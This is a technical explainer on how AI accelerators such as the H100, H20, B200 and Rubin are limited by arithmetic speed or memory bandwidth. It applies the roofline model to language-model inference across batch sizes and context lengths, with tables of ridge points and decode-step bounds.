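# Which AI workloads depend on accelerator generation and hardware access

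## How AI chips are limited by arithmetic and by memory

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the matrix arithmetic used in AI models. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs) for data centres, and the largest maker is the US company Nvidia. The two speeds that matter most in an accelerator are its calculation rate, measured in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), and its memory bandwidth, the number of bytes per second it can move between its memory and its arithmetic units. A floating-point operation is a single addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part. An AI workload usually reaches one of these two limits well before the other, and which one it reaches first depends on the kind of work.

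Two Nvidia chips, the H100 and the H20, show how much this can matter. Nvidia designed the H20 to stay within US export limits on chips for China. It has about a seventh of the H100's arithmetic speed but about a fifth more memory bandwidth. Shortly before the H20 went into mass production, *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023) put it more than 20% ahead of the H100 at inference, which means running a finished model. *Ban the H20* (Somala) gives it 20% more text per second at peak and 25% less delay between successive pieces of text when the chip serves few requests at once. The 20% is almost exactly the ratio of the two bandwidths (4.0 to 3.35 terabytes per second), so it looks more like a calculation than a test result.

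Measurements support a slightly weaker claim. *AReaL-Hex* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compared the H20 with the H800, a variant of the H100 for the Chinese market that matches its arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth, on models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. At hourly rents of $1.85 for the H20 and $5.28 for the H800, generating text cost 2.72 times as much on the H800, while training cost 3.12 times as much on the H20. These costs and rents imply that the H20 ran at roughly 95% of the H800's speed in generation and about a ninth of it in training.

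A buyer who knows only the arithmetic speeds would get the first of those comparisons badly wrong. Forecasters can make the same mistake when they rank one country's chips against another's, so Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* compares chips on data transfer as well as computing power. The mistake matters more when governments make it. *The H20 Problem*, a 2025 brief from the think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), counted pending Chinese orders for about 1.3 million H20s, worth over $16 billion, at a time when the US thresholds covered arithmetic performance but not memory bandwidth. Twenty former national security officials and experts later argued in a letter to the US Department of Commerce that the H20 was not outdated and beat the H100 at inference, according to The Decoder's *Former officials say Nvidia's H20 chip will aid China's military AI*.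 Nvidia rejected the criticism. Whether the letter was right depends on the kind of inference.

### What a language model does when it runs

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer's input and output are tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. Its weights, also called parameters, are numbers set during training. There are usually billions of them, arranged in matrices. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes it through a stack of layers, each of which multiplies it by several weight matrices. After the last layer, the model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software picks one.

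Each layer has two main parts. The feed-forward network, which typically holds most of the weights, processes each token separately. Attention lets a token draw on the tokens before it. The model computes a query, a key and a value from each token's vector. It compares the current token's query with the keys of all the earlier tokens, turns the scores into proportions that add up to one, and uses those proportions to average the values.

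The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change as the text grows, so the software stores them in the KV cache instead of recomputing them. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (Singh, 2026) calculates the cache's size for Llama-3-70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights. The model has 80 layers, each with 8 sets of keys and values, and each key or value is 128 numbers long. At two bytes per number, the cache takes 327,680 bytes per token. A single request with 128,000 tokens then needs 42 gigabytes of cache, in addition to 140 gigabytes for the weights.

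Inference has two phases. In prefill, the model processes all the prompt's tokens together and fills the KV cache. In decode, it generates the answer one token per step for each request, and every step has to read the weights and the whole cache from memory again. A request's context length is the number of tokens in its prompt and its output so far. Software can process many requests in the same decode step, and the number of requests in a step is the batch size. One read of the weights serves the entire batch, but each request has its own cache, so the amount of cache to read grows in proportion to the batch size.

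Training starts with the same forward pass through the layers. The model predicts each next token in the training text, and the software measures the error. A backward pass then goes through the layers in reverse and computes each weight's gradient, which is the direction and rate at which the error would change if that weight changed slightly. An optimiser uses the gradients to adjust the weights. Common optimisers such as Adam also keep running averages of past gradients for each weight. These averages, called the optimiser state, take up memory in addition to the weights and gradients. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so the usual rule of thumb is six operations per weight per token for training and two for inference. Patel and Singh (2026) use this rule in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* to estimate 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations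 for Llama-3-70B, which Meta trained on 15 trillion tokens. Because the training text is known in advance, the chip can process thousands of tokens at once, as in prefill.

### The roofline model

What decides between the two limits is the arithmetic intensity of the work, the number of operations it performs for each byte it moves from memory. Suppose a task needs F operations and moves B bytes. On a chip with peak speed P and bandwidth W, the arithmetic takes at least F/P seconds and the data movement at least B/W seconds. A chip can calculate and move data at the same time, so the task takes at least as long as the slower of the two. Dividing F by that time gives the highest speed the chip can reach on the task:

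attainable FLOP/s = min(peak FLOP/s, arithmetic intensity × memory bandwidth)

This is the roofline model, which *Roofline* (Williams, Waterman and Patterson, 2009) proposed for the multicore processors of the time. It is named for the shape of its graph, which plots attainable speed against intensity. Speed rises along a slope set by memory bandwidth, then levels off at the chip's peak FLOP/s. The line flattens at the ridge point, which equals peak FLOP/s divided by memory bandwidth. Work with intensity below the ridge point is memory-bound, meaning that faster memory would speed it up but faster arithmetic would not. The reverse is true of work above it, which is compute-bound. The H100's ridge point is about 295 FLOP per byte and the H20's is about 37.

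The 2009 paper used the term "operational intensity" because the measure was meant to count only the traffic that reaches main memory after the chip's small caches have absorbed the rest. Recent work on AI hardware mostly uses "arithmetic intensity" for much the same measure, counting traffic to and from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory beside an accelerator's processor.

Williams and colleagues illustrated the model by comparing two generations of AMD chip. The Opteron X4 used the same socket as its predecessor, the Opteron X2, and had the same peak memory bandwidth, but its peak arithmetic speed was slightly more than four times higher. This moved the ridge point from 1.0 to 4.4 operations per byte. A program with an intensity of 1 or less could not benefit from the extra arithmetic speed.

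### One matrix, one vector and a hundred vectors

The basic operation in these workloads is multiplying a weight matrix by a vector. A matrix of 10,000 by 10,000 weights occupies 200 megabytes in BF16, a format that uses 16 bits, or two bytes, per number. Multiplying it by one vector takes one multiplication and one addition per weight, or 200 million operations in total, so the arithmetic intensity is 1 FLOP per byte.

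Multiplying the same matrix by 100 vectors at once takes a hundred times as many operations, or 20 billion. The chip still reads the matrix only once, and the vectors going in and out add only 4 megabytes, so the intensity rises to 98. The table applies the roofline formula to both cases and to a third with 1,000 vectors. Each time is a calculated lower bound, followed in brackets by the limit that sets it.

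| Vectors | Operations | Data moved | FLOP per byte | Least time on H100 | Least time on H20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 billion | 200 MB | 1 | 60 µs (memory) | 50 µs (memory) |
| 100 | 20 billion | 204 MB | 98 | 61 µs (memory) | 135 µs (arithmetic) |
| 1,000 | 200 billion | 240 MB | 833 | 202 µs (arithmetic) | 1,351 µs (arithmetic) |

On the H100, multiplying a matrix by a hundred vectors takes practically the same time as multiplying it by one, because the chip can do the arithmetic in the time it needs to read the matrix. The H20 is faster for a single vector, by the ratio of the two chips' memory bandwidths. It loses that lead at about 44 vectors, and at 1,000 it is 6.7 times slower, which is the ratio of their arithmetic speeds.

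With BF16 weights, the intensity is about equal to the number of vectors, provided the vectors are few enough that the weights dominate the memory traffic. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) derives this for a matrix of any shape. In decode, the number of vectors is the batch size, so at a batch size of one an H100 can use only about 1/300 of its arithmetic speed, however good the software. In prefill, it is the number of prompt tokens, which quickly becomes large. *HBM Is Not All You Need* (2026) puts the start of compute-bound prefill at around 1,000 tokens. In its measurements on an A100, the Nvidia generation before the H100, prompts of about 4,000 tokens left about 97% of the memory bandwidth unused.

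Production systems can also switch from one limit to the other. *Together with SGLang* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes running H20s at large scale for the Chinese company Ant Group. A lightweight predictor drafts the next few tokens, and the main model checks them all in one step, so longer drafts mean more arithmetic for each read of the weights. At a batch size of one, longer drafts raised output from 43 to 52 tokens per second. At 32 requests per chip, they cut output from 675 to 554 tokens per second, because the H20 had no spare arithmetic speed and the work on rejected drafts was wasted.

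Whether a task is memory-bound thus depends on the chip, as *KernelSight-LM* (2026) notes about GPU generations in general. *GQLA* (Meng and Pan, 2026) gives an example from the attention design of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. In its standard form on a single chip, the design performs about 242 FLOP per byte of cache. That is below the H800's ridge point of 295 but far above the 31 of the H20-3e, a version of the H20 with faster memory, so the design is limited by memory on the H800 and by arithmetic on the H20-3e.

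A newer chip can also improve performance much less than its peak speed suggests. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) compares Nvidia's B300 with an older chip of the H20-3e's class, which has 141 gigabytes of memory. In the number formats that each chip used, the B300 had about 45.6 times the peak arithmetic speed and 1.67 times the memory bandwidth. When serving one request at a time, the best measured rate on the H20s was 271 tokens per second, against a reported 383.7 on B300s, a ratio of 1.42. The H20 system was heavily tuned and the B300 figure was only a reference point, so the ratio probably understates the B300's advantage a little. Still, it is far closer to the 1.67-fold difference in bandwidth than to the 45.6-fold difference in arithmetic speed.

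The roofline sets a limit on performance rather than predicting it, so the ratio could fall below even 1.67. *Analytical Modeling and Optimal GPU Provisioning for Disaggregated LLM Inference* (2026) found that roofline estimates differed from measured decode times on the H100 by 35 to 47%. At small batch sizes, much of the time in each step is fixed overhead, such as starting many small programs on the chip, which counts of operations and bytes don't include.

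### Memory capacity, links and number formats

Memory capacity, the links between chips and number formats also matter. *All About Rooflines*, in How To Scale Your Model, lists memory capacity as a bound alongside arithmetic and bandwidth. It determines whether the weights and caches fit on a chip. Llama-3-70B takes up 140 gigabytes, for example, which is more than the 80 gigabytes of one H100. When a model is too large for one chip, several chips must exchange intermediate results, and a slow link can hold up fast processors. Number formats affect both sides of the roofline calculation. Weights in FP8 (8 bits) or FP4 (4 bits) take fewer bytes to read, and *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (Poperszky, 2026) counts 4 FLOP per byte for a single vector with 4-bit weights. A chip with circuits for the smaller format can also calculate faster in it.

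## How accelerator generations differ

The first step in working out which limit applies to a task is to calculate the chip's ridge point from two speeds on its specification sheet. The A100's ridge point is 312 trillion operations per second divided by 2.039 trillion bytes per second, or 153 FLOP per byte.

The table repeats the division for ten chips. Most of the figures come from Nvidia. Those for the V100 and A100 are from its datasheets (2019 and 2021), and the rest are from its web pages for the H100, the H200, the HGX boards that carry eight B200s or B300s, and the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 chips from the newest generation, Rubin. The figures for the MI300X, made by Nvidia's US rival AMD, come from Singh. The H20 figures are widely reported ones, and the Ascend 910C figures come from a roadmap that its maker, the Chinese company Huawei, published in September 2025.

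| Chip | Launch | Dense BF16, TFLOP/s | Lowest native floating-point format | Memory, GB | Memory bandwidth, TB/s | Chip-to-chip, GB/s | Ridge point, FLOP per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2017 | 125 (FP16) | FP16 | 32 | 0.9 | 300 | 139 |
| A100 80GB | 2020 | 312 | BF16 | 80 | 2.04 | 600 | 153 |
| H100 | 2022 | 989 | FP8 | 80 | 3.35 | 900 | 295 |
| H200 | 2023 | 989 | FP8 | 141 | 4.8 | 900 | 206 |
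| H20 | 2023 | 148 | FP8 | 96 | 4.0 | 900 | 37 |
| B200 | 2024 | 2,250 | FP4 | 192 | 8.0 | 1,800 | 281 |
| B300 | 2025 | 2,250 | FP4 | 288 | 8.0 | 1,800 | 281 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 4,000 | FP4 | 288 | 19.2 | 3,000 | 208 |
| AMD MI300X | 2023 | 1,307 | FP8 | 192 | 5.3 | 896 | 247 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 2025 | about 800 | BF16 | 128 | 3.2 | 784 | about 250 |

A TFLOP/s is a trillion floating-point operations per second. The V100 doesn't support BF16, so its figure is for FP16, the other common 16-bit format. The ridge points are calculated from peak figures, which no chip sustains in practice.

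### Old chips lag less in bandwidth

The A100 has 32% of the arithmetic speed of its successor, the H100, but 61% of its memory bandwidth. It is therefore slower at both compute-bound and memory-bound work, but the smaller gap in bandwidth gives it what economists call a comparative advantage in memory-bound work. An owner of both chips gets the most out of them by giving that work to the A100, even though the H100 would do it faster.

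The gap between the A100 and the B200 is wider. By the roofline formula, the B200 is 3.9 times as fast as the A100 for a task below 153 FLOP per byte, and 7.2 times as fast for one above 281 FLOP per byte.

The ridge point nearly doubled with the H100, but since then memory bandwidth has roughly kept up with BF16 arithmetic. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 and 43% more bandwidth, so its ridge point is lower, at 206. Rubin has 1.8 times the BF16 speed of the B200 and 2.4 times the bandwidth. An A100 has 8% of Rubin's BF16 speed and 11% of its bandwidth, so its comparative advantage in memory-bound BF16 work is much smaller against Rubin than against an H100.

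### Number formats by generation

Rubin compares differently with other generations in smaller number formats. A chip supports a format natively if it has circuits that multiply numbers in that format directly. A chip without these circuits can still store weights in the small format and convert them before multiplying, which reduces memory traffic but doesn't speed up the arithmetic.

Nvidia's tensor cores are circuits that multiply small matrices in a single instruction. Slides from ALCF (2021), a US supercomputing centre, list only FP16 for the V100's tensor cores, but also list BF16 and the integer formats INT8 and INT4 for the A100's. According to Nvidia's *Inside NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra*, Hopper then added FP8, and Blackwell added NVFP4, a 4-bit format in which each block of 16 values shares a scaling factor.

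On the H100 and B200, halving the size of the numbers doubles the peak speed. The B200 reaches 2,250 TFLOP/s in BF16, 4,500 in FP8 and 9,000 in FP4. Rubin's peak speed more than quadruples from 4,000 TFLOP/s in BF16 to 17,500 in FP8, then doubles to 35,000 in FP4. The ridge point in each chip's smallest floating-point format has therefore risen from 153 on the A100 to 591 on the H100, 1,125 on the B200 and 1,823 on Rubin.

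Smaller weights also take fewer bytes to read, so these figures overstate the change. A clearer measure is the number of vectors that must share one read of a weight matrix before the work becomes compute-bound. This number is about 295 on an H100 in either BF16 or FP8, and about 281 on a B200 in BF16, FP8 and FP4. On Rubin it is about 208 in BF16 but 456 in FP8 or FP4, so most of Rubin's extra arithmetic speed is available only to models that use FP8 or FP4. An A100 running in BF16, its fastest floating-point format, has less than 2% of Rubin's FP8 speed but 11% of its bandwidth.

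New generations can also be slower in some formats. The A100 performs 624 trillion INT8 operations per second and the B200 about 4,500 trillion, but the B300 performs fewer than 200 trillion and Rubin 250 trillion. For a model that calculates in INT8, the A100, released in 2020, therefore has 2.5 times the peak speed of Rubin, a 2026 chip. The model's operator would have to convert it to FP8 or FP4 to benefit from the newer chip.

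Two chips can also share a ridge point and still differ. The B200 and B300 have the same BF16 speed and bandwidth, and therefore the same BF16 roofline, but the B300 has 50% more memory and 50% more dense FP4 speed, and it computes exponentials about twice as fast. Attention uses exponentials to turn its scores into proportions, and circuits separate from those for matrix arithmetic calculate them. Nvidia lists 4.5 trillion exponentials per second for Hopper, 5 trillion for Blackwell and 10.7 trillion for the B300. Matrix arithmetic became more than twice as fast between Hopper and Blackwell while exponentials barely sped up, creating a bottleneck that is not reflected in the ridge point.

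### Mistakes in reading specifications

The most common mistake is to use a peak speed that assumes sparsity. Since the A100, Nvidia's tensor cores have been able to skip half of the multiplications if two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. This doubles the peak speed, but only for models whose developers have set weights to zero in that pattern. Ordinary models have dense matrices, so the dense figure applies. Nvidia's H100 page lists BF16 speed as 1,979 TFLOP/s with an asterisk, and speeds without sparsity are half as high, according to a footnote in an early version of Nvidia's H100 datasheet (2024). A reader who missed the asterisk would get a ridge point of 591 and mistake a good deal of compute-bound work for memory-bound work.

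Nvidia quotes some speeds with sparsity and others without, even on the same page. Its HGX page lists 36,000 TFLOP/s in BF16 for a board of eight B200s and 32,000 for a board of eight Rubins, but the new board looks slower only because the B200 figure assumes sparsity and the Rubin figure doesn't. Without sparsity, the B200 figure is 18,000. Mixing the two kinds of figure can also overstate the new chip's advantage. When Nvidia launched Rubin in January 2026, it advertised five times Blackwell's FP4 speed for inference, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES*. That compares a sparse figure for Rubin with a dense one for Blackwell. When both figures are dense, Rubin is 3.5 times as fast.

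Comparisons across number formats exaggerate speedups in the same way. In its A100 datasheet, Nvidia advertised 20 times the V100's speed for training. That ratio matches the A100's sparse speed in TF32, a shortened substitute for 32-bit numbers, divided by the V100's speed in full 32-bit arithmetic. In FP16 on dense matrices, the A100 is 2.5 times as fast. Nvidia's claim that the B300 has 7.5 times Hopper's speed compares FP4 with FP8, and in FP8 alone the ratio is 2.5. The 45.6-fold gap between the B300 and the H20 class in LMSYS's comparison also mixes formats, and in BF16 it shrinks to 15-fold. Such ratios combine the gain from a new chip with the gain from a new format. They are accurate for a buyer who would run FP4 on the new chip and FP8 on the old one, but a buyer whose model needs BF16 gets only the gain from the chip.

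Specifications may describe a chip, a board or a whole rack. Nvidia's Rubin page has separate columns for all three, listing BF16 speeds of 288,000 TFLOP/s for the rack, 8,000 for a "superchip" with two GPUs and 4,000 for a single GPU. The ridge point is about 207 in every column, provided that the speed and memory bandwidth come from the same column. Comparing whole systems can hide large differences between chips. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire, of the US think tank the Council on Foreign Relations, notes that Huawei markets its CloudMatrix 384, which has 384 Ascend 910Cs, as a competitor to Nvidia's 72-chip racks. By the figures in the table, the Huawei system would reach about 307,000 TFLOP/s in BF16, slightly more than a Rubin rack, although each of its chips is a fifth as fast as a Rubin chip.

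Chips with the same name can also have different specifications. The table uses the H100 SXM, the version for servers with fast links between chips, which has a ridge point of 295. The H100 NVL has faster memory and a ridge point of 214. The H100 PCIe, which fits a standard expansion slot, has a ridge point of 400 based on early datasheet figures. The A100 with 40 gigabytes of memory has a ridge point of 201 rather than 153. Servers may also provide less memory than the chip's maximum. Nvidia's DGX B200 datasheet (2026) lists 1,440 gigabytes for eight chips, or 180 each instead of 192. Nvidia's DGX B300 datasheet works out at about 263 gigabytes and 7.75 TB/s per chip, instead of 288 gigabytes and 8 TB/s.

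Figures for new chips can change after launch. Rubin's memory bandwidth was listed as 22 TB/s at launch, although SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, expected the first shipments to be closer to 20 because memory suppliers were struggling to reach the speeds Nvidia wanted. In late October 2026, *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* (Amir, 2026) reported that Nvidia had edited the specification. *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait*, from the Hungarian outlet PCWPlus, gave the new figures as 19.2 TB/s for memory and 3 TB/s, down from 3.6, for chip-to-chip links. On boards with eight Rubins, total memory bandwidth fell from 176 to 130 TB/s, or about 16 per chip. Because the arithmetic speed didn't change, Rubin's ridge point rises from 182 by the launch figures to 208 in the current rack and 246 on the current eight-chip board.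 Nvidia's HGX page still lists the old bandwidth and labels it preliminary.

Manufacturers usually quote a link's speed as the sum of both directions. Nvidia's V100 page labels its 300 GB/s as bidirectional, and the H100's 900 GB/s likewise means 450 GB/s each way. Singh compares the full 900 GB/s with the H100's memory bandwidth and finds the link 3.7 times slower. For data going in one direction, such as a KV cache moving from one chip to another, the link is 7.4 times slower than memory.

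Finally, a chip's total memory bandwidth isn't always available to every part of it. The B200 has two dies (pieces of silicon) in one package. Each die connects directly to half of the memory at 4 TB/s, and a 10 TB/s link joins the two. The full 8 TB/s is available if the software spreads data evenly over both halves, because they can deliver it simultaneously and the link is fast enough to carry what each die needs from the other. If all the data for a step sits in one half, Singh calculates a maximum of 4 TB/s. The MI300X has eight compute dies, and the same calculation gives it 0.66 TB/s in the worst case, an eighth of its total. Both limits are bounds from a simple model rather than measurements. Singh notes that current software places the KV cache without regard to the dies. That should scatter a large cache over both halves, so the worst case is probably rare on the B200.

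### Restricted chips

A restricted chip can have the same arithmetic speed as an older chip and still suit quite different work. The H20 is from the same generation as the H100 and H200, and McGuire describes it as a degraded H200. Its arithmetic is slower than the H200's, but it kept most of the H200's other capabilities, including 83% of the memory bandwidth, the same link speed and native FP8.

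The H20 is three years newer than the A100 and has almost twice its memory bandwidth, but less than half its arithmetic speed in BF16. By the roofline formula, the H20 is faster on tasks below about 73 FLOP per byte and the A100 is faster above that, so neither age nor BF16 speed alone determines which chip is faster. In FP8, the H20's arithmetic speed doubles to 296 TFLOP/s, nearly level with the A100's 312 TFLOP/s in BF16.

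Nvidia cut back other restricted chips in different ways. It reduced the H800's chip-to-chip speed from 900 to 400 GB/s, which matters only when many chips work together. It also proposed a Blackwell chip for China, the B30A, with one die instead of two. McGuire reports that the H200 has 20% more memory bandwidth than the B30A, which implies about 4 TB/s for the B30A, or half the B300's bandwidth. Its arithmetic speed would also be about half the B300's, so the B30A would behave like a smaller B300 and would not be especially suited to memory-bound work. President Trump had declined to allow its sale when McGuire wrote in December 2025.

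US controls affect Huawei differently, by limiting the equipment Chinese factories can use to make chips. The Ascend 910C is slower than the H100 in arithmetic and about equal in bandwidth, so its ridge point of about 250 is much nearer to the H100's than to the H20's. McGuire puts it at 80% of the H200's total processing performance (TPP), the export-control measure that multiplies operations per second by the bit length of the numbers. However, DeepSeek researchers found that it performed only 60% as well as an H100. The 910C also lacks native FP8 and FP4. This doesn't lower its TPP, because halving the bit length cancels out a doubling of speed.

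The two Ascend 950 chips on Huawei's roadmap for 2026 have a lower TPP than the 910C, which McGuire sees as a possible sign of manufacturing trouble. TPP doesn't measure memory bandwidth, so a lower TPP doesn't by itself make the newer chips worse at memory-bound work. But according to McGuire, Huawei plans no chip with more memory bandwidth than the H200 until the Ascend 960, due in late 2027.

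## Calculating the limit on text generation from batch size and context length

A chip's specification sheet gives its ridge point. Whether text generation falls above or below that point depends on the arithmetic intensity of decode, which varies with the model, the batch size and the context length. Singh derives this intensity from the number of operations in one decode step and the number of bytes the chip reads from memory during that step.

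### Operations and bytes in one decode step

In each layer, attention runs as a number of parallel heads, and each head has its own query. In grouped-query attention, which the Llama 3 models use, several heads share one set of keys and values, which makes the KV cache smaller. The derivation uses these symbols:

| Symbol | Meaning | Llama-3-70B in BF16 |
|---|---|---|
| P | Weights in the model | 70 billion |
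| L | Layers | 80 |
| n_q | Query heads per layer | 64 |
| n_kv | Sets of keys and values per layer | 8 |
| g | Queries sharing each set (n_q / n_kv) | 8 |
| d_h | Numbers in each query, key or value | 128 |
| w_p | Bytes per weight | 2 |
| w_kv | Bytes per number in the KV cache | 2 |
| b | Batch size | varies |
| s | Context length in tokens | varies |

Each request sends one new token through the model per step, which takes 2P operations for the weights. Attention comes on top. In each head, comparing the query with s keys takes 2·s·d_h operations, and averaging s values takes the same again. Over all heads and layers, this makes 4·L·n_q·d_h·s operations per request, so for the whole batch:

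operations per step = b × (2P + 4·L·n_q·d_h·s)

The chip reads the weights once per step and a separate cache for each request. A cache holds one key and one value per token for every set in every layer, which explains the factor of 2 in the second term:

bytes per step = P·w_p + 2·b·L·n_kv·d_h·s·w_kv

For Llama-3-70B, a step therefore takes b × (140 billion + 2.62 million × s) operations and moves 140 gigabytes of weights plus 327,680 × b × s bytes of cache.

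The counts leave out a few small terms. The operations that turn attention scores into proportions would add less than 0.6%, and other traffic, such as the vectors passing between layers, comes to at most 0.26 megabytes per request. The byte count also assumes that the attention software reads each cache exactly once per step, as efficient programs do.

Under the roofline model, the minimum time for a step is the larger of two values, operations divided by peak compute speed and bytes moved divided by memory bandwidth. *Evaluating Inference Compute for Generative AI* (2026) applies this bound to a model with 70 billion FP8 weights on one H100. Reading the weights takes 21 milliseconds, so a single request can get no more than 48 tokens per second. Because the context grows by one token at every step, *Hardware Co-Design Scaling Laws via Roofline Modelling for On-Device LLMs* (Sun, Jiang and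 colleagues, 2026) calculates a separate time for each output token and adds them up. If the chip stays memory-bound throughout, step time grows linearly with context, so the total can be estimated from the average context. A 12,000-token answer to a 2,000-token prompt then takes about as long as 12,000 steps at a context of 8,000 tokens.

### Why batching helps with the weights but not with the cache

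Dividing the operations by the bytes gives the intensity of decode:

intensity = b × (2P + 4·L·n_q·d_h·s) / (P·w_p + 2·b·L·n_kv·d_h·s·w_kv)

At very short contexts, the terms containing s vanish and the intensity is 2b/w_p, which for BF16 weights equals the batch size. At very long contexts, the caches are much larger than the weights and the intensity approaches 2g/w_kv, which is 8 FLOP per byte for Llama-3-70B in BF16. The batch size cancels out of this limit, so larger batches can't raise it.

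How To Scale Your Model's *All About Transformer Inference* attributes the difference to reuse. The whole batch uses the same weights, so an extra request adds arithmetic without adding weight traffic. But it adds attention operations and cache traffic in equal proportion, so the intensity of attention does not change. That intensity rises only when queries within a request share keys and values. If eight queries use each key and value that the chip reads, the intensity is 8 instead of 1.

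The intensity of the whole step is the average of the intensities of the weight part and the cache part, weighted by the bytes each part moves. At a batch size of 32, the weight part has an intensity of 32 and the cache part 8, so a longer context lowers the average. At a batch size of 1, the weight part has an intensity of 1 and the cache part still has 8, so a longer context raises the average. The two intensities are equal at b = g·w_p/w_kv, which is a batch size of 8 for Llama-3-70B in BF16. At that batch size, context length does not affect the intensity of the step.

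The table gives the calculated intensity of Llama-3-70B in BF16. The last row gives the ceiling, 2g/w_kv + P/(L·n_kv·d_h·w_kv·s), which the intensity approaches as the batch grows without limit.

| Batch size | 2,048 tokens | 8,192 tokens | 32,768 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| 8 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 32 | 28.8 | 22.9 | 14.9 | 10.3 |
| 128 | 82.4 | 42.7 | 19.1 | 11.0 |
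| 256 | 119.4 | 50.0 | 20.0 | 11.2 |
| Unlimited | 216.6 | 60.2 | 21.0 | 11.3 |

Increasing the batch from 8 requests to 256 raises the arithmetic intensity fifteenfold at 2,048 tokens, but by only 40% at 128,000 tokens. No entry for an actual batch size reaches the ridge point of the A100 (153), B200 (281) or H100 (295), but four exceed that of the H20 (37).

*LIMINAL* (2025) modelled decode independently and found the same pattern. It calculated that the intensity of Llama-3-405B at a batch size of 32 falls towards 32 FLOP per byte as the context grows. Singh's long-context limit is also 32 FLOP per byte if each number in the cache takes one byte, because 16 queries share each set of keys and values in Llama-3-405B. In the *LIMINAL* calculations, the intensity of DeepSeek-V3 rose with context, because its attention design does far more arithmetic per byte of cache.

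### When the cache outweighs the weights

At short contexts a decode step mostly reads weights, and at long ones it mostly reads cache. Setting the two terms of the byte count equal gives the crossover context length:

s* = P·w_p / (2·b·L·n_kv·d_h·w_kv)

For Llama-3-70B in BF16, a server reads more cache than weights once its caches hold more than about 427,000 tokens in total (batch size times context length). That crossover comes at a context length of 427,000 tokens for a single request, 13,400 tokens for a batch of 32 and 1,700 tokens for a batch of 256.

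Smaller models reach the crossover at shorter context lengths. For a batch of 32, Singh puts it at 3,800 tokens for Llama-3-8B and 49,000 for Llama-3.1-405B. The 8B model crosses over earlier than the 70B model because it has about a ninth as many weights but its cache per token is two-fifths as large.

The crossover affects how much an operator gains from shrinking the cache or enlarging the batch. It doesn't change which kind of chip is best, because a chip with a high ridge point is memory-bound on both sides. At 128,000 tokens, Singh calculates that storing Llama-3-70B's cache in 2 bits per number instead of 16 would speed up decode by at most 1.25 times for a single request, but by up to 4.82 times for a batch of 32. Larger batches help most before the crossover. While the weights account for most of the memory traffic, doubling the batch nearly doubles a memory-bound chip's output,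 since each step takes hardly any longer. At the crossover, doubling the batch makes the step 1.5 times as long, so output rises by a third. Far beyond the crossover, a larger batch adds almost no output.

### Two workloads on four servers

Comparing servers with eight A100s, H100s, H20s or B200s shows how much batch size can matter. Suppose each server runs Llama-3-70B in BF16, with the weights and caches spread evenly over its eight chips. Each server then has eight times the speed and bandwidth of one chip, ignoring the time the chips spend exchanging results.

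One workload has 32 requests with 8,192 tokens of context each, and the other has 128 requests with 2,048 tokens each. Both total 262,144 tokens, so each step reads 140 gigabytes of weights and 86 gigabytes of cache, or 226 gigabytes in all. The 32 requests take 5.2 trillion operations per step, or 23 FLOP per byte read, while the 128 requests take 18.6 trillion, or 82 FLOP per byte.

The times in the table are calculated lower bounds for one step, in milliseconds. The last two columns give the larger of the memory time and the arithmetic time.

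| Server | Bandwidth, TB/s | BF16 speed, TFLOP/s | Memory time, either workload | Arithmetic time, 32 requests | Arithmetic time, 128 requests | Bound, 32 requests | Bound, 128 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × A100 | 16.3 | 2,496 | 13.8 | 2.1 | 7.5 | 13.8 (memory) | 13.8 (memory) |
| 8 × H100 | 26.8 | 7,912 | 8.4 | 0.7 | 2.4 | 8.4 (memory) | 8.4 (memory) |
| 8 × H20 | 32.0 | 1,184 | 7.1 | 4.4 | 15.7 | 7.1 (memory) | 15.7 (arithmetic) |
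| 8 × B200 | 64.0 | 18,000 | 3.5 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 3.5 (memory) | 3.5 (memory) |

With 32 requests, the H20 server's minimum time is shorter than the H100 server's, by the ratio of their bandwidths. With 128 requests, the H20 server is the slowest of the four, behind even the A100 server. The other three servers have the same minimum time for 128 requests as for 32, so their maximum output quadruples. The H100 server's maximum rises from about 3,800 to 15,200 tokens per second, while the H20 server's rises only from about 4,500 to 8,100.

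Even the smaller batch uses most of the H20's arithmetic speed. Liu (2026), in *Think Before You Grid-Search*, points out that the share of a chip's arithmetic speed in use, divided by the share of its bandwidth in use, always equals the intensity of the work divided by the ridge point. A server that used its full bandwidth on the 32 requests would therefore use 62% of its arithmetic speed with H20s, 15% with A100s and 8% with H100s or B200s. An operator with H100s can thus add many more requests than one with H20s before arithmetic adds any time.

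These bounds flatter the H20 slightly. A single roofline for the whole step assumes that the chip can do the arithmetic for the weights while it is reading the caches, although within each layer attention has to finish before the feed-forward network starts. How To Scale Your Model gives a stricter formula, which adds the two parts:

step time = cache bytes / bandwidth + the larger of (2·b·P / peak FLOP/s) and (weight bytes / bandwidth)

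This changes only one figure in the last two columns. The H20 server's bound for 128 requests rises from 15.7 to 17.8 milliseconds, because it now spends 2.7 milliseconds reading caches and then 15.1 on the arithmetic for the weights. By the same formula, the H20 server loses its lead over the H100 server at about 46 requests with 2,048 tokens of context each, and at about 51 with 8,192. It falls behind the A100 server at about 88 requests with 2,048 tokens each. With 8,192 tokens each, it stays ahead of the A100 server at any batch size, because the A100s' slow memory takes so long to read the caches.

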